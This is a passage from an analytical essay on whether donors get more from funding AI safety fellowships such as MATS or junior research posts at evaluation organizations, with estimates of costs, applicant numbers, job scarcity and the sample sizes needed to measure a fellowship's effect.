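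But a post at a small nonprofit may not last two years. In December 2025, Palisade Research had enough money for about seven more months, or roughly the length of two and a half MATS programmes. A funder had promised to match donations up to $1,133,000. Palisade said that raising that amount would help it operate through 2026 and hire two to four research engineers and two or three people to explain its work to the public. An engineer can be new to AI safety, but Palisade did not describe any of these as training posts. Transluce told donors their money would help it attract senior technical staff. Donations to newer evaluation organizations therefore don't necessarily pay for training junior researchers.

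Fellowships can also be made longer. MATS has offered some fellows an extension in London, and Kidd planned a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. If a donor mainly wants to pay for longer supervision, a similar residency for junior researchers might be simpler than a new organization with its own research programme, management and fundraising.

### Redwood Research as a training ground

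Hobbhahn's example of an employer that trained good people was Redwood Research, which does not mainly run evaluations. Redwood offered both jobs and short courses, so its record could in principle show which did more to train people.

The limited evidence favours courses, since most of the people who credited Redwood in Bergal's survey were referring to its courses. But a course can take more people than a small laboratory can employ, and the survey doesn't report how many people took each route, so a job may still have had more effect on each person.

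Three former Redwood employees later worked for evaluation organizations. Daniel Ziegler and Lawrence Chan joined METR, and Palisade Research lists Benjamin Weinstein-Raun as a senior researcher. But Ziegler had already worked on safety at OpenAI, and Weinstein-Raun had also been at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Redwood may have made them better researchers without adding them to the field, much as METR did with some of its own staff.

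An evaluation organization could copy Redwood's courses without hiring everyone who attends. If two senior evaluators each spent a month teaching a class of 20, their time would cost about $67,000 at $400,000 a year each, or $3,300 per student. These students would be far less likely to become researchers than people who spent two years in a job, but an organization could afford to teach many more of them.

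### Were places or jobs scarce?

Hobbhahn complained in 2023 that able people could not find jobs. Training places were also scarce. For the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15%) and lacked the money to take as many as its mentors wanted. An extra donation could therefore have let MATS train more people immediately.

Competition for places has since become much stronger. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for winter 2024–25, 1,454 for summer 2025, 1,296 for winter 2025–26, and 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, or one for every 18 applicants, compared with one place for every seven applicants in winter 2023–24.

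The 2,090 people who missed out were not necessarily all suitable. Mentors put only 188 applicants on their ranked lists. With about 120 offers, some 68 people whom a mentor had considered worth ranking did not get one at first, and that number is a better starting point for estimating the shortage. The number of suitable people was probably higher, since a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten candidates. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so adding up applications from several rounds would count many people more than once.

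By 2026 jobs were probably scarcer than training places, at least for juniors. The organizations on the public list of technical safety organizations employed about 645 people in September 2025. If the number of researchers grows by a quarter each year, as Kidd estimated, that means roughly 160 new posts. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships in the same year, including some in policy. If a fifth of them held more than one fellowship and half of the rest went back to university, about 900 would still be looking for work. After the new posts were filled, more than 700 of them would have to take policy jobs, replace people who leave the field, join organizations missing from the list or live on research grants.

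Some people respond by taking another fellowship. A check of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine programmes found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Some of them may have wanted to try a different subject, but this is also what one would expect if many could not find a job after their first.

### Hazell's case and the oversupply objection

In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), Julian Hazell urged donors to fund more training programmes. He had worked at Open Philanthropy for two years, and the programmes' returns had surprised him.

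Hazell saw employers competing for the few people who could be productive immediately, while many talented people could not enter the field because they lacked training, connections or knowledge of it. He thought a three-month programme could sometimes close that gap, and a three-month stipend costs little compared with most other spending on AI safety. He also thought training was a safe use of money, because nobody yet knows which research or policies will matter most and skilled people can change direction. People who benefit from a programme often later teach others. Hazell largely credited his own career to such a programme.

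Hazell did not publish the figures behind his view of the returns. He cited growth in applications, which he had heard about from at least four organizations in about a year. This shows demand for places, but a programme can become popular without having much effect on participants' careers. Hazell's experience as a grantmaker deserves some weight, but readers can't check his estimate.

A commenter under the post worried about Horizon, a fellowship for people going into American policy, which Hazell recommended to smaller donors. The commenter thought its fellows were clearly able and got important positions, but might not use them to reduce the worst risks. Another commenter thought the returns on training could be negative if programmes end up recruiting for Anthropic. The first commenter replied with figures showing that 80% of MATS alumni worked on safety and 10% on making AI more capable.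 If each person working on capabilities cancels out the work of one safety researcher, 100 alumni still add the equivalent of 70 safety researchers. The gain disappears only if each cancels out eight or more. But 27% of alumni worked at AI companies, so the result also depends on whether safety work there helps.

The objection that the field trains too many researchers is harder to dismiss. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that new research programmes could still do a lot of good if they bring in more senior people or fill particular gaps. The organizers of a 2026 residency for managers and other generalists expected smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top 10%. Employers had told them that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract five or fewer. The organizers were recruiting for their own programme,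 which may have influenced their view, but METR's recent advertisements also suggest that employers want experience that a new fellow doesn't have.

Hazell and his critics can both be right, because employers may lack people with five years of experience while hundreds of people with three months of it look for work. Another fellowship does little to fix that shortage, since the missing experience comes from years of supervised research. This is the best argument for spending more on employment, but it applies only to employers that hire juniors.

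### Accepted and narrowly rejected applicants

The obvious way to measure what a programme adds is to compare people it accepted with people it almost accepted. In 2026 an evaluation specialist checked 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published such a comparison. Most either asked participants what difference the programme had made or didn't look into the question.

Harvard's People Lab did something similar for government careers in *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, which used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships. The study compared how employment changed over time for fellows and for finalists who did not take part, so that lasting differences between the groups would not distort the result. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government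 job. The gap shrank later but was still clear eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists found work just as often, but more of them worked in universities, consulting, law or other private firms.

If MATS had the same effect, 80% of its fellows would work in AI safety and 50% would have done so anyway. Each fellow would count as 0.3 of an added researcher, so at $48,000 per fellow, each added researcher would cost $160,000. If everyone Transluce hired were an added researcher who stayed in the field, and its findings were worthless, each would cost $816,000 over two years. The findings would have to be worth about 80% of that for the job to match the fellowship. If two years of work made people twice as valuable as a fellowship does, the share would fall to about 61%.

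The 30-point figure may not apply outside government. Government hiring is slow and sometimes involves examinations and security clearances, so a fellowship that gets people past those barriers could have an unusually large effect. The finalists may also have differed from the fellows in ways that only began to matter later.

### How large a study would have to be

A similar study at MATS would need some care. In summer 2026, software scored applicants on research skill (50% of the total), technical ability (35%) and softer skills (15%). Roughly the top 600 went on to the final stage, where mentors made their own choices. Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would reveal little, because most of those just above it did not get a place either. Applicants below the cutoff could also reach the final stage by three other routes, as MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*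 explains.

A better comparison would be between the last person each mentor accepted and the first person on that mentor's waiting list. Researchers could check whether each was working in AI safety 18 months later. Public profiles would show this for most people, including those who would ignore a survey. The researchers should publish their definition of safety work in advance, and the person who classifies the jobs should not know whom the mentors accepted.

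The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. For each group it is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of fellows in safety work, and p₂ is the same share for the comparison group. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. Rejected applicants may get into a later round, which makes the groups more alike. The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of them do and that they benefit as much as the original fellows. Both columns assume p₁ is 80%.

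| True effect of the fellowship | People per group | People per group if a quarter get in later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 36 | 63 |
| 15 percentage points | 136 | 233 |
| 10 percentage points | 291 | 502 |

With about 68 people left on the waiting lists, one round could be enough to detect an effect of 30 points. Detecting an effect of 10 points might take eight rounds, or nearly three years at the three rounds a year MATS has announced. Several programmes could detect it sooner by combining their data.

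Evaluation organizations would find this much harder. Detecting even a 30-point effect would require 36 junior employees and 36 people who narrowly missed the same jobs, and METR has only about 35 staff. Several employers would have to pool years of hiring records. Donors could therefore learn within a couple of years whether fellowships work, but they may have to rely on judgement about evaluation jobs for much longer.

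The comparison also measures the programme's effect on borderline applicants. Some organizers think most of a programme's value comes from its best two or three participants, and that no rejected applicants are comparable to them. Others reply that these participants would have entered the field anyway, so the programme adds less in their case. A donor deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs the borderline figure, but that figure doesn't show whether the whole programme is worthwhile.

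### When trainees compete for the same jobs

Fellows can get safety jobs at a much higher rate than rejected applicants even when the fellowship adds nobody to the field. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 people who just missed out compete for 130 safety jobs. The fellows get 80 of the jobs and the others get 50, a gap of 30 percentage points. Without the fellowship, each group would have got 65. The fellowship may have helped employers choose better, and the fellows may do better work, but the number of researchers is 130 either way.

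A fellowship place is less likely to add a researcher when jobs are scarce. A place in 2023 might have added one if employers could not fill their posts without trained people. But if hundreds of trained people are already looking for the same posts in 2026, another place mainly changes who gets hired. An organization that creates a new post for a junior increases the number of researchers, unless the money or supervisors it uses would have supported a similar post elsewhere.

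In those circumstances, an extra junior post at an existing evaluator would usually be better value. It would cost about $470,000 over two years, or about $518,000 with a MATS place first, compared with $816,000 for an average post at Transluce. But METR has advertised mostly for experienced people despite having plenty of money, so a donor may not be able to fund a junior post there. A new organization could provide such posts if its founders can supervise juniors and would not otherwise be doing so, and if it reserves posts for people who have never had a safety job.
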